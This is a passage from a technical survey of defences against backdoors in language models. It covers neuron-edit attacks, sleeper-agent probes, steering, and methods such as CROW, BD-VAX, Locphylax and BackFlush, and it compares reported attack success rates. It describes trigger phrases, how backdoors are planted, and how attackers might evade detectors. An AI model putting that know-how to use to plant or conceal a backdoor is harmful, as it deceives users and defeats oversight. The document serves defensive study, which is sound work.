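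Training thousands of models is feasible for small image classifiers but not for large language models. Adapters take little enough compute to train that the approach becomes practical again. Lelle's results for the larger Qwen model suggest that the collection has to use the same base model as the suspect model, at least for a detector that uses the weights.

### Looking for edited neurons

An attacker can also edit a finished model without training it. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues rewrite a few dormant neurons, which give almost no output on ordinary text, in the model's last MLP. Each edited neuron promotes one token of a command when the trigger is present. The trigger can be an ordinary string, such as a date on the screen of a computer-using agent. On an 8-billion-parameter agent model, editing seven neurons out of more than 12,000 produced the attacker's command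 in at least 98.8% of triggered tests.

Anyone with the original weights could find this edit by subtraction, since only seven neurons would differ. Detection is harder for a defender who has only the edited model. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that advanced AI agents can identify the anomalous weights. Detectors that the agents built without a reference model flagged 91.4% of edited models and 9.7% of unedited ones.

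How useful this is depends on how common such edits are. If 10 of 10,000 public models had been edited, the detectors would flag about nine of them along with 969 clean models. A flag would then justify looking more closely, and perhaps requesting the original weights, but not concluding that the model has a backdoor. Fine-Pruning removes the kind of neuron that these edits change, so it might disable the command.

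### A probe built from generic questions

Labelled activations give a baseline within the suspect model itself. The labels can mark which prompts contain the trigger, as they do for NEEDLE's backdoor direction, but MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues (2024) found that much less specific labels could work. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, they ask the model a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" and record its activations with the answer "yes" and with the answer "no". The probe's direction is

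d = mean activation with "yes" − mean activation with "no".

For a new prompt with activation h, the score is d · h. A high score suggests that the model is about to misbehave. The questions don't refer to the trigger or to the particular harm the attacker wants.

The test models came from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024). They behave well until something in the prompt, such as the year, indicates they are in real use, and they keep this behaviour through standard safety training. The probes predicted with a ROC-AUC above 0.99 when these models would misbehave.

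MacDiarmid and colleagues did not know why the models represented their coming misbehaviour so clearly, and thought it might result from how researchers had trained them. A model that became deceptive without anyone intending it might not do the same. They concluded that the probes alone were not a solution to detecting such models.

A user would also have to choose a layer and a threshold. They could set the threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate using only ordinary prompts, but they would need triggered prompts to measure how many attacks the probe catches at that threshold.

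### Trying to switch backdoors off

If a defender can use a direction to detect when the backdoor is active, pushing the activations the other way might deactivate it. This technique, called steering, replaces the activations h with h − αv while the model runs, where v is the direction and α sets the strength of the push.

Harabor and colleagues tried it on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They built a direction from the six questions in MacDiarmid and colleagues' post and compared it with random directions. The comparison matters because any strong enough push disrupts a model, which may then stop following its backdoor along with everything else. The direction from the questions did no better than the random ones. No single push switched off the backdoor across a family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but as Harabor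 and colleagues point out, a user wouldn't normally know the trigger.

They also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage from steering. A model may still pick the right letter when its written answers have become much worse, so anyone testing a steered model needs to read what it writes.

These results are consistent with the earlier ones, because MacDiarmid and colleagues claimed only that the probe could detect a state. Detection requires the score d · h to differ between triggered and ordinary prompts, while changing the behaviour requires the rest of the network to use the component of h along d when it produces the attacker's output.

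A direction that detects a backdoor may not be enough to remove it. Suppose activations have two coordinates, and are (0, 0) on ordinary prompts and (4, 3) on triggered ones. Later layers produce the attacker's output whenever the second coordinate is above 2. A probe along (1, 0) detects every triggered prompt, because its value is 4 on those and 0 on ordinary ones. But subtracting 4 along that direction leaves (0, 3), so the backdoor still works. Subtracting the full difference between triggered and ordinary activations, (4, 3), gives (0, 0) and switches the backdoor off. A direction computed from this difference includes whatever the backdoor uses, along with things it doesn't, such as the first coordinate here.

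The same push can do harm on prompts without the trigger. If a harmless prompt has activations of (0, 1), subtracting (4, 3) gives (−4, −2), which the later layers may never have received in training. A defender who can't tell which prompts contain the trigger has to apply the push to all of them.

A probe can track a model's answers closely even when its direction has little effect on them. In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) asked four families of models to answer as a European scholar from the year 1500. The models called 41% to 89% of that period's false beliefs true, compared with 3% to 6% normally, and the outputs of truth probes shifted the same way. Removing the probes' directions reduced the effect by at most 13%. A probe at the answer position had a correlation of at least 0.82 with the models' answers but accounted for no more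 than 18% of the effect.

Directions may not have a fixed meaning. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one steering vector that produced four different behaviours at four different strengths. In another experiment, two vectors that each worked for their own task produced an unrelated behaviour when added together. Hewitt trained these vectors specifically to behave this way, so the results show that this is possible but not that it is typical. They are still a good reason to test a vector at every strength a defender plans to use.

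A probe is still useful even if its direction has no effect on the model's output, because an operator can withhold the model's answer whenever the probe's score is high. The backdoor stays in the weights, so the probe has to run for as long as the model is in use.

A direction for the attacker's general aim may not even help to detect a backdoor by reading activations. In *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models from six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some of the backdoors made the models comply with harmful requests, so they measured the strength of each model's refusal direction and compared it with that of a clean fine-tuned copy. The differences were too small to use for detection. The test favoured the defender, since few real defenders have a clean copy with the same fine-tuning.

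Hughes and colleagues found it easier to see that something was wrong with the models than to find the backdoors. Many unrelated words could also make the models comply with harmful requests, and their scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, were up to 10 points higher or 7.5 points lower than those of clean copies. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, which presents a benchmark for such methods, similarly concludes that some techniques can flag a poisoned model but none reliably finds the backdoor.

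## Methods said to need no prior knowledge

Several recent defences for language models are said to work without knowing the trigger or the target output, and without a clean reference model. These descriptions can be misleading. SANDE-P, for example, needs the first token of the attacker's response. All the methods below use clean data, and most also assume that the attacker's backdoor works like one the defender can make.

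### Smoothing the changes between layers

In a language model, each layer usually changes a token's hidden state only a little. Min, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *CROW*, compared a clean and a backdoored Llama-2-7B model and found that a trigger caused larger changes in the early and middle layers of the backdoored one. Their method trains the model to keep the hidden states of neighbouring layers similar, so that a trigger can no longer cause a large change.

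If h(l, t) is the hidden state of token t after layer l, the consistency loss is

C = average over layers and tokens of [1 − cos(h(l, t), h(l − 1, t))].

The defender has no triggers to train on, so CROW makes a substitute. It moves every number in the token embeddings e by a small amount, ε = 0.1, in whichever direction increases C:

e′ = e + ε · sign(∂C/∂e).

It then trains the model to minimise its ordinary loss on clean text plus α times the consistency loss at e′.

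Small disturbances can grow from layer to layer, which is the argument for limiting how much each layer can enlarge them. If each of 32 layers can enlarge a disturbance by 10%, the total growth can reach about 21-fold, compared with at most 1.4-fold if the limit is 1%. But training on a hundred clean examples doesn't guarantee the lower limit everywhere, because a layer that barely changes its input on those examples could still react sharply to other inputs.

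Min and colleagues used 100 clean instructions for CROW, and each repair took under four minutes. They tested five attacks, which placed one or more of three phrases in the prompt: "BadMagic", "Discussing OpenAI" and "Current year: 2024". On Llama-2-7B, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 33.2% to 0.5% when the target output was an insult, and from 84.1% to 4.7% when it was a refusal. CROW also reduced the ASR of a backdoor triggered by the topic of Joe Biden from 38.1% to 0.6%, so it isn't limited to triggers that are odd phrases.

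However, the weight α depended on the target output. Min and colleagues used 5.5 for insults and malicious code, and 11 for refusals. In one refusal attack, the attack success rate was still 19.6% after repair, and they report that raising α by 1 brought it below 3%. A defender who did not know the trigger would not have seen the 19.6% and would have had no reason to raise α.

The defender could always use the higher weight, but on a code model, raising α from 5.5 to 11 lowered the MT-Bench score from 3.95 to 3.23. Even at the lower weight, the repaired Llama-2-7B models in the insult tests averaged 3.77, compared with 5.27 after plain fine-tuning on the same 100 examples.

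The substitute triggers matter most for refusals. Without them, the same attack's remaining ASR rises from 19.6% to 49.0%. Min and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows about CROW might train a backdoor that disturbs the layers less, but they did not test this.

### Planting backdoors to locate another

*Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, 2026) presents BD-VAX, a method it compares to vaccination. The defender plants several harmless backdoors in copies of the suspect model, finds which parts of the network change, and suppresses those parts in the suspect model.

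The method came from experiments on a poisoned Llama-2-7B model. Li and Kim undid the changes that poisoning had made to one kind of module at a time. Undoing them in the attention modules left the backdoor working, while undoing them in all the MLPs removed it. They had to undo the changes in at least 12 consecutive MLPs to remove the backdoor, and it survived even when they shuffled the changes between layers. Lamparth and Reuel had found that the early MLPs mattered most in a much smaller model, but in Llama-2-7B the association between trigger and behaviour seems to exist in many layers at once.

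BD-VAX has five steps:

1. Choose 500 clean instructions, and make a second copy of each with an invented trigger and an unwanted response, such as "PurpleWolf" and "You are garbage!"
2. Fine-tune one copy of the suspect model on both sets and another on the clean set only. Subtract the second copy's weights from the first's to get the difference Δᵢ.
3. Repeat this with different instructions, triggers and responses, for a total of N = 6 pairs of models.
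4. Score every channel in the MLPs and suppress those with the highest scores.
5. Fine-tune the result on about 200 clean examples.

Both models in a pair start from the suspect model and are trained on the same clean data, so subtracting one from the other should cancel most of what they share, including the attacker's backdoor. The method therefore needs no clean reference model.

If Δᵢⱼ is the change in channel j in pair i, the channel's score is

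sⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖Δᵢⱼ‖ + λ · [2/(N(N − 1))] Σ max(0, cos(Δᵢⱼ, Δₖⱼ)),

where the second sum covers every two pairs i < k. The first term measures how much the channel changes, and the second measures whether it changes in the same direction each time. Li and Kim set λ to 0.01.

Here are three invented channels with two weights each and N = 2:

| Channel | Change in pair 1 | Change in pair 2 | Mean size | Alignment | Score |
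|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.03, 0.04) | (0.03, 0.04) | 0.05 | 1 | 0.06 |
| B | (0.03, 0.04) | (0.04, −0.03) | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| C | (0.09, 0) | (−0.09, 0) | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |

Channel A ranks above B because A's changes agree, but C ranks first even though its two changes are exactly opposite. With λ this small, the second term can add at most 0.01 to any score.

Li and Kim tested each term separately on a Llama-2-7B model with a refusal backdoor. Utility is average accuracy on ten tests.

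| Score used | ASR | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 100% | 56.62 |
| Size only | 10.26% | 58.86 |
| Alignment only | 77.04% | 59.88 |
| Both | 10.66% | 59.42 |

The size of the changes accounts for almost all of the backdoor removal. Adding alignment, which measures whether the changes point the same way, raised utility by about half a point and barely changed the attack success rate (ASR). Planting several backdoors still helped, as the ASR was 40.91% with one pair of models and 10.66% with six. But most of that benefit may have come from averaging the sizes of the changes rather than from finding changes that point the same way.

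### How much to suppress

BD-VAX suppresses a share of the network that varies by model and by what the defender can edit. A defender who can edit all the weights gives the chosen channels new random values. A defender who can edit only a LoRA adapter sets the adapter's changes to those channels to zero.

| Model | All weights | Adapter only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3% of MLP channels | 35% |
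| Llama-2-13B | 8% | 40% |
| Mistral-7B | 8%, plus 2 attention heads | 40%, plus 8 attention heads |

Suppressing attention heads was essential on Mistral, although attention had seemed unimportant in the Llama experiments. In one adapter test, suppressing 40% of the MLP channels and two heads left an attack success rate of 53.27%. Suppressing four heads instead of two lowered it to 23.23%, and suppressing eight lowered it to 8.12%. With 20% of the channels and two heads suppressed, the rate was 75.88%.

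Li and Kim say that the best ratio varies by model and task and needs tuning for each deployment. A defender who does not know the trigger would have to tune the ratio on one more planted backdoor that is left out of the scoring, and assume that the attacker's backdoor responds to suppression in the same way.

With these settings, BD-VAX reduced the average ASR of five insult attacks to 2.10% on Llama-2-7B and 3.20% on Llama-2-13B when the defender could edit all the weights. For refusals, the averages were 6.67% and 26.46%. Editing only the adapter gave a lower average for refusals on the larger model, 12.94%, so more access did not always help.

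### Adding known triggers and removing them

Defenders can also plant backdoors that override the attacker's. *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called Locphylax. The defender first trains the suspect model to answer "What can I say" whenever the prompt contains "Make life better" or "Ahihihihihi". In the paper's experiments, the model then tended to give the same answer to the attacker's trigger. Finally, the defender trains the model to answer normally when prompts contain the planted triggers, which should also restore the normal answer to the attacker's trigger.

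To strengthen the effect, Locphylax adds a clustering loss to the planting stage. Let h be the model's final hidden state for a prompt, and μ₁ and μ₂ the average states for prompts with each known trigger. The loss is

average of [‖h − μ₁‖² + ‖h − μ₂‖²] for trigger 1 + the same average for trigger 2.

This added loss pulls the two groups together and makes each one tighter. Its weight is a power of ten that brings it to roughly the size of the ordinary loss. For instance, if the added loss starts at 400 and the ordinary loss at 3, the weight is 0.01.

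Lin and colleagues show plots in which the attacker's trigger and the planted ones form a single cluster in the last layer. Such plots reduce thousands of dimensions to two and can distort distances, so a separate test on a Qwen model is more convincing. The attacker's trigger depended most on attention heads in layer 18 before planting and on heads in layer 4 afterward, as the planted triggers did. The two backdoors had apparently come to share part of their mechanism.

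The main tests used a film-review task in which the attacker's trigger made the model add "Aha" before its answer:

| Model | ASR before | After plain fine-tuning | After Locphylax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95.60% | 41.47% | 5.88% |
| Llama-3-8B | 94.98% | 90.29% | 2.92% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.33% | 89.58% | 4.42% |

Locphylax also worked on backdoors that attackers had planted through human feedback or by editing weights, leaving ASRs of at most 8.25%. It did less well when the trigger was a sentence structure beginning with an adverb, as in "Maliciously, write a script...", leaving an ASR of 23.07%. The triggers that Locphylax itself planted were fixed phrases, so the model may have learned to ignore out-of-place phrases but not unusual structures.

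The defender needs some clean examples from the model's training data, which someone who downloads a model usually does not have. Similar data from another source might work, but the experiments do not cover this.

### Adding ordinary data and removing it

Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) report in *BackFlush* that the added material needn't contain a backdoor. They train the suspect model on trivia questions, which represent its ordinary task, and on science questions, which serve as auxiliary data. Then they make it unlearn the science questions while continuing to train it on the trivia.

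One version unlearns by gradient ascent. The other takes the average hidden state h of the auxiliary examples in the last layer and trains the model to turn it in the opposite direction:

L = 1 − cos(h, −h₀),

where h₀ is the state before unlearning. The loss starts at 2, when h still equals h₀, and reaches 0 when h points the other way. This version was gentler on the model. On Mistral it raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 5.73 to 6.39, while gradient ascent raised it to 10.52. It also preserved the watermark, a hidden signature that lets an owner identify the model and works much like a backdoor.

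Rachapudi and colleagues report that the second version reduced the ASR from over 93% to below 1% on all three models. The cause is hard to determine because the model trained on clean trivia questions throughout, and the study has no comparison model trained on them without the science questions. Plain fine-tuning might account for some of the improvement.

BackFlush's detection step also needs a clean model. It measures the loss of both models on prompts with a new, invented backdoor, and flags the suspect if

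L(clean model) − L(suspect model) > a threshold.

The method is based on the idea that a model with one backdoor learns another more easily. In the tests, a gap in loss appeared whether the suspect model had one backdoor or nine. But a suspect model could also have a lower loss because its fine-tuning data resembled the probe. Users could skip detection and run the removal step on every model, but this would damage the clean ones.

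Other details make the results hard to rely on. The text says the Llama and Qwen models have about one billion parameters, but the results table lists eight and seven billion. In a test of different trigger types, three pairs of starting figures match, to two decimal places, the averages that Lin and colleagues gave for three models. For example, the ASR of 95.60% and accuracy of 93.45% listed for typing errors are the same as Lin and colleagues' averages for Mistral. These matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence, so those starting figures are doubtful.

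### When unlearning one trigger suppresses others

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* tests the idea behind these methods more directly, because each model contains several known backdoors. Each trigger was three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". Two backdoors switched the language to French or German, two made the text positive or negative, two changed it to upper or lower case, and two produced the fixed sentences "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE".

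The researchers then removed one backdoor at a time. They added its trigger to 1% of a set of web texts, kept the normal continuations, and trained for 20 steps. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Removing the "BOB" backdoor left the French one nearly unchanged.

Fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived when the researchers removed other kinds of backdoor, with average success rates near 100%. However, removing a fixed-sentence backdoor weakened some of the others. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* suggests that a fixed sentence may depend on a broader or more robust mechanism than a general behaviour such as changing the language.

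The control model was trained on the same amount of web text without any triggers, about 84 million tokens, and kept all its backdoors. The effect of training on a known trigger therefore did not come from the additional clean data alone.

To explain which backdoors are suppressed when another is removed, the researchers measured how much each removal changed the activations in every attention head and MLP. They calculated the distance between two removals by adding up the absolute differences between these amounts. Suppose a model has three components, and removing the French backdoor changes them by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. If removing the German one changes them by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, the distance between the two removals is 0.2. If removing "BOB" changes them by 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, its distance from the French removal is 1.3. Removals that were close by this measure tended to suppress each other's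 backdoors.

A defender can't calculate this distance for an unknown backdoor, because calculating it requires removing the backdoor first. The distance also doesn't include direction, so two removals that push a component equally far in opposite directions get the same value.

### Does the attacker's backdoor resemble the defender's?

Methods that plant a backdoor depend on the attacker's backdoor sharing enough of its internal mechanism with the defender's. Suppose each backdoor's trigger shifts the network's activations by 1 unit, and the attacker's output appears only if more than 0.7 of that shift remains. The defender plants a backdoor that shifts activations along (1, 0), then blocks that direction. If the attacker's backdoor shifts activations along (0.8, 0.6), only 0.6 of the shift remains and the backdoor stops working. If it shifts them along (0.2, 0.98), 0.98 remains and the backdoor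 still works.

BD-VAX gives the clearest evidence that it matters how closely the planted backdoor resembles the attacker's. Channels chosen for an attack that produces insults also worked against four other insult attacks with different triggers, and reduced the attack success rate of the most successful one from 60% to 5%. But when Li and Kim used the same channels against a refusal backdoor, the success rate was still 84.26%, compared with 7.54% for channels chosen for refusals. They conclude that the defender has to plant backdoors from the same domain as the attacker's.

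BD-VAX requires the defender to know what kind of behaviour the backdoor produces, though not the attacker's words, which is a large exception to "no prior knowledge". BEEAR has much the same requirement. A defender who isn't sure could plant insults, refusals and malicious code and suppress the channels for all three, but this would take more training, do more damage to the model, and still miss a behaviour that nobody had thought of.

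Locphylax seems to tolerate greater differences, since planting "What can I say" helped remove backdoors that added a word, changed a label or produced harmful instructions. This may be because the two methods use planted backdoors differently. BD-VAX looks for channels that connect a trigger to a response, and those channels may depend on the response. Locphylax first teaches the model one reaction to strange phrases and then teaches it to ignore them, so the attacker's original response may matter less. If so, Locphylax should depend more on the form of the trigger, which would fit its weaker result on sentence structures. This is only a guess, because the two papers use different models and attacks.

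The study of Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning, a defence for language models, found that some backdoors also respond to words other than the true trigger. This is mildly encouraging for planting methods, although an attacker could prevent this by including similar phrases with normal responses in the poisoned data.

Most of these tests probably overstate how closely an attacker's backdoor would resemble the defender's, because the same researchers usually plant both, using similar phrases, data and fine-tuning. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* is a partial exception, since some of its models acquired their language backdoors during pretraining and the others later, and removal still carried over between them. But Khaddaj and colleagues' argument that any feature can serve as a trigger also applies here, and an attacker need not choose a backdoor like the defender's.

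The following table lists what the defender still has to supply:

| Method | Clean data | Other material | Choices that depend on the model or attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROW | 100 instructions | None | The weight α, which differs for refusals |
| BD-VAX | 500 instructions for each of six pairs, and about 200 for repair | Six invented triggers and responses | The kind of behaviour; the share of channels and number of heads |
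| Locphylax | Part of the task's training data | Two invented triggers and a response | The form of the triggers |
| BackFlush | Data for the ordinary task | Auxiliary questions; a clean model for detection | The detection threshold |
| Unlearning one known trigger | Web text | A known backdoor in the model | Which backdoor to remove |

### When different papers test the same method

CROW's results vary more than those of any other method here. Li and Kim repeated its tests on the same types of model with the same five kinds of attack. The figures below are average ASRs, except for code, where there was one attack:

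| Model and target output | Min and colleagues | Li and Kim |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, insult | 33.2% → 0.5% | 28.2% → 8.7% |
| Llama-2-13B, insult | 57.2% → 2.1% | 52.4% → 24.5% |
| Mistral-7B, insult | 53.3% → 1.8% | 57.8% → 40.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, refusal | 84.1% → 4.7% | 82.0% → 51.4% |
| Llama-2-13B, refusal | 90.1% → 7.0% | 87.7% → 68.4% |
| CodeLlama-7B, malicious code | 63.4% → 0.9% | 67.4% → 24.4% |
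| CodeLlama-13B, malicious code | 73.0% → 3.0% | 76.3% → 25.3% |

The backdoors were about equally strong before repair, so the difference must come mainly from the repair. Li and Kim attribute it to the learning rate. Min and colleagues trained an adapter at 0.001, five times the rate that Li and Kim consider normal for adapters (0.0002). For the results in the table, Li and Kim trained all the weights at 0.00001. They also report that plain fine-tuning at 0.001 greatly reduced the ASR without CROW's consistency loss, but they give no figures.

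The two papers' results for plain fine-tuning on the malicious-code backdoor fill part of that gap:

| Plain fine-tuning | Examples | ASR left, CodeLlama-7B | ASR left, CodeLlama-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Kim, all weights, rate 0.00001 | 200 | 64.13% | 71.23% |
| Li and Kim, adapter, rate 0.0002 | 200 | 31.47% | 46.17% |
| Min and colleagues | 100 | 3.07% | 9.92% |

Min and colleagues give no separate learning rate for plain fine-tuning, so they probably used 0.001 here as well. If so, a higher learning rate removed most of this backdoor with half as many examples and no special loss. In that case, CROW itself reduced the ASR on CodeLlama-7B beyond that from about 3% to about 1%.

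The MT-Bench scores also fit this explanation. After using CROW to repair a Llama-2-7B model backdoored with the same insult attack, Min and colleagues measured a score of 3.80 and Li and Kim measured 5.54. Li and Kim's smaller learning rate kept more of the model's ability but also more of the backdoor. Wu and Wang had already seen this trade-off in image classifiers.

But the learning rate can't explain everything. For refusals on Llama-2-7B, Min and colleagues report an average ASR of 66.4% after plain fine-tuning and 4.7% after CROW. If both used the same rate, the consistency loss made a large difference. Li and Kim may also have used a different weight α, which affects refusals most, but they do not state its value. Running CROW and plain fine-tuning at each of the three learning rates, on the same backdoored models, would separate these effects.

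BD-VAX has likewise done worse in later tests. Kim and colleagues report that its ASR averaged 37.58% on Gemma 3 and 27.75% on Qwen3, across attacks that targeted refusals, insults and malicious code. Averaged over the same three kinds of target, Li and Kim's original results give about 4% for their 7-billion-parameter Llama models and 11% for the 13-billion ones. Their higher figure of 26.46% on Llama-2-13B is for refusals alone, and BD-VAX did much better on the other two targets.

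The suppression settings could account for much of this. Li and Kim list ratios for two Llama models and one Mistral model, so applying BD-VAX to Gemma or Qwen means choosing new ones. On Mistral, changing the ratio alone moved the ASR between 8% and 76%. BD-VAX still did much better than plain fine-tuning in Kim and colleagues' tests. A user with a new model will probably get results closer to the later figures than the original ones, because they too must choose the ratio without seeing its effect on the attacker's backdoor.

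Locphylax also did worse when Rachapudi and colleagues tested it, leaving ASRs of 13.28% on Mistral, 27.12% on Llama and 22.88% on Qwen, compared with 3% to 6% in the original tests. Rachapudi and colleagues used more varied attacks, with typing errors and repeated words as triggers and hate speech and false news as target outputs. Locphylax may therefore depend on a resemblance that the original attacks happened to have. But the inconsistencies in the BackFlush paper make its figures weak evidence, and BackFlush's designers had less reason to find the best settings for a rival method than for their own.
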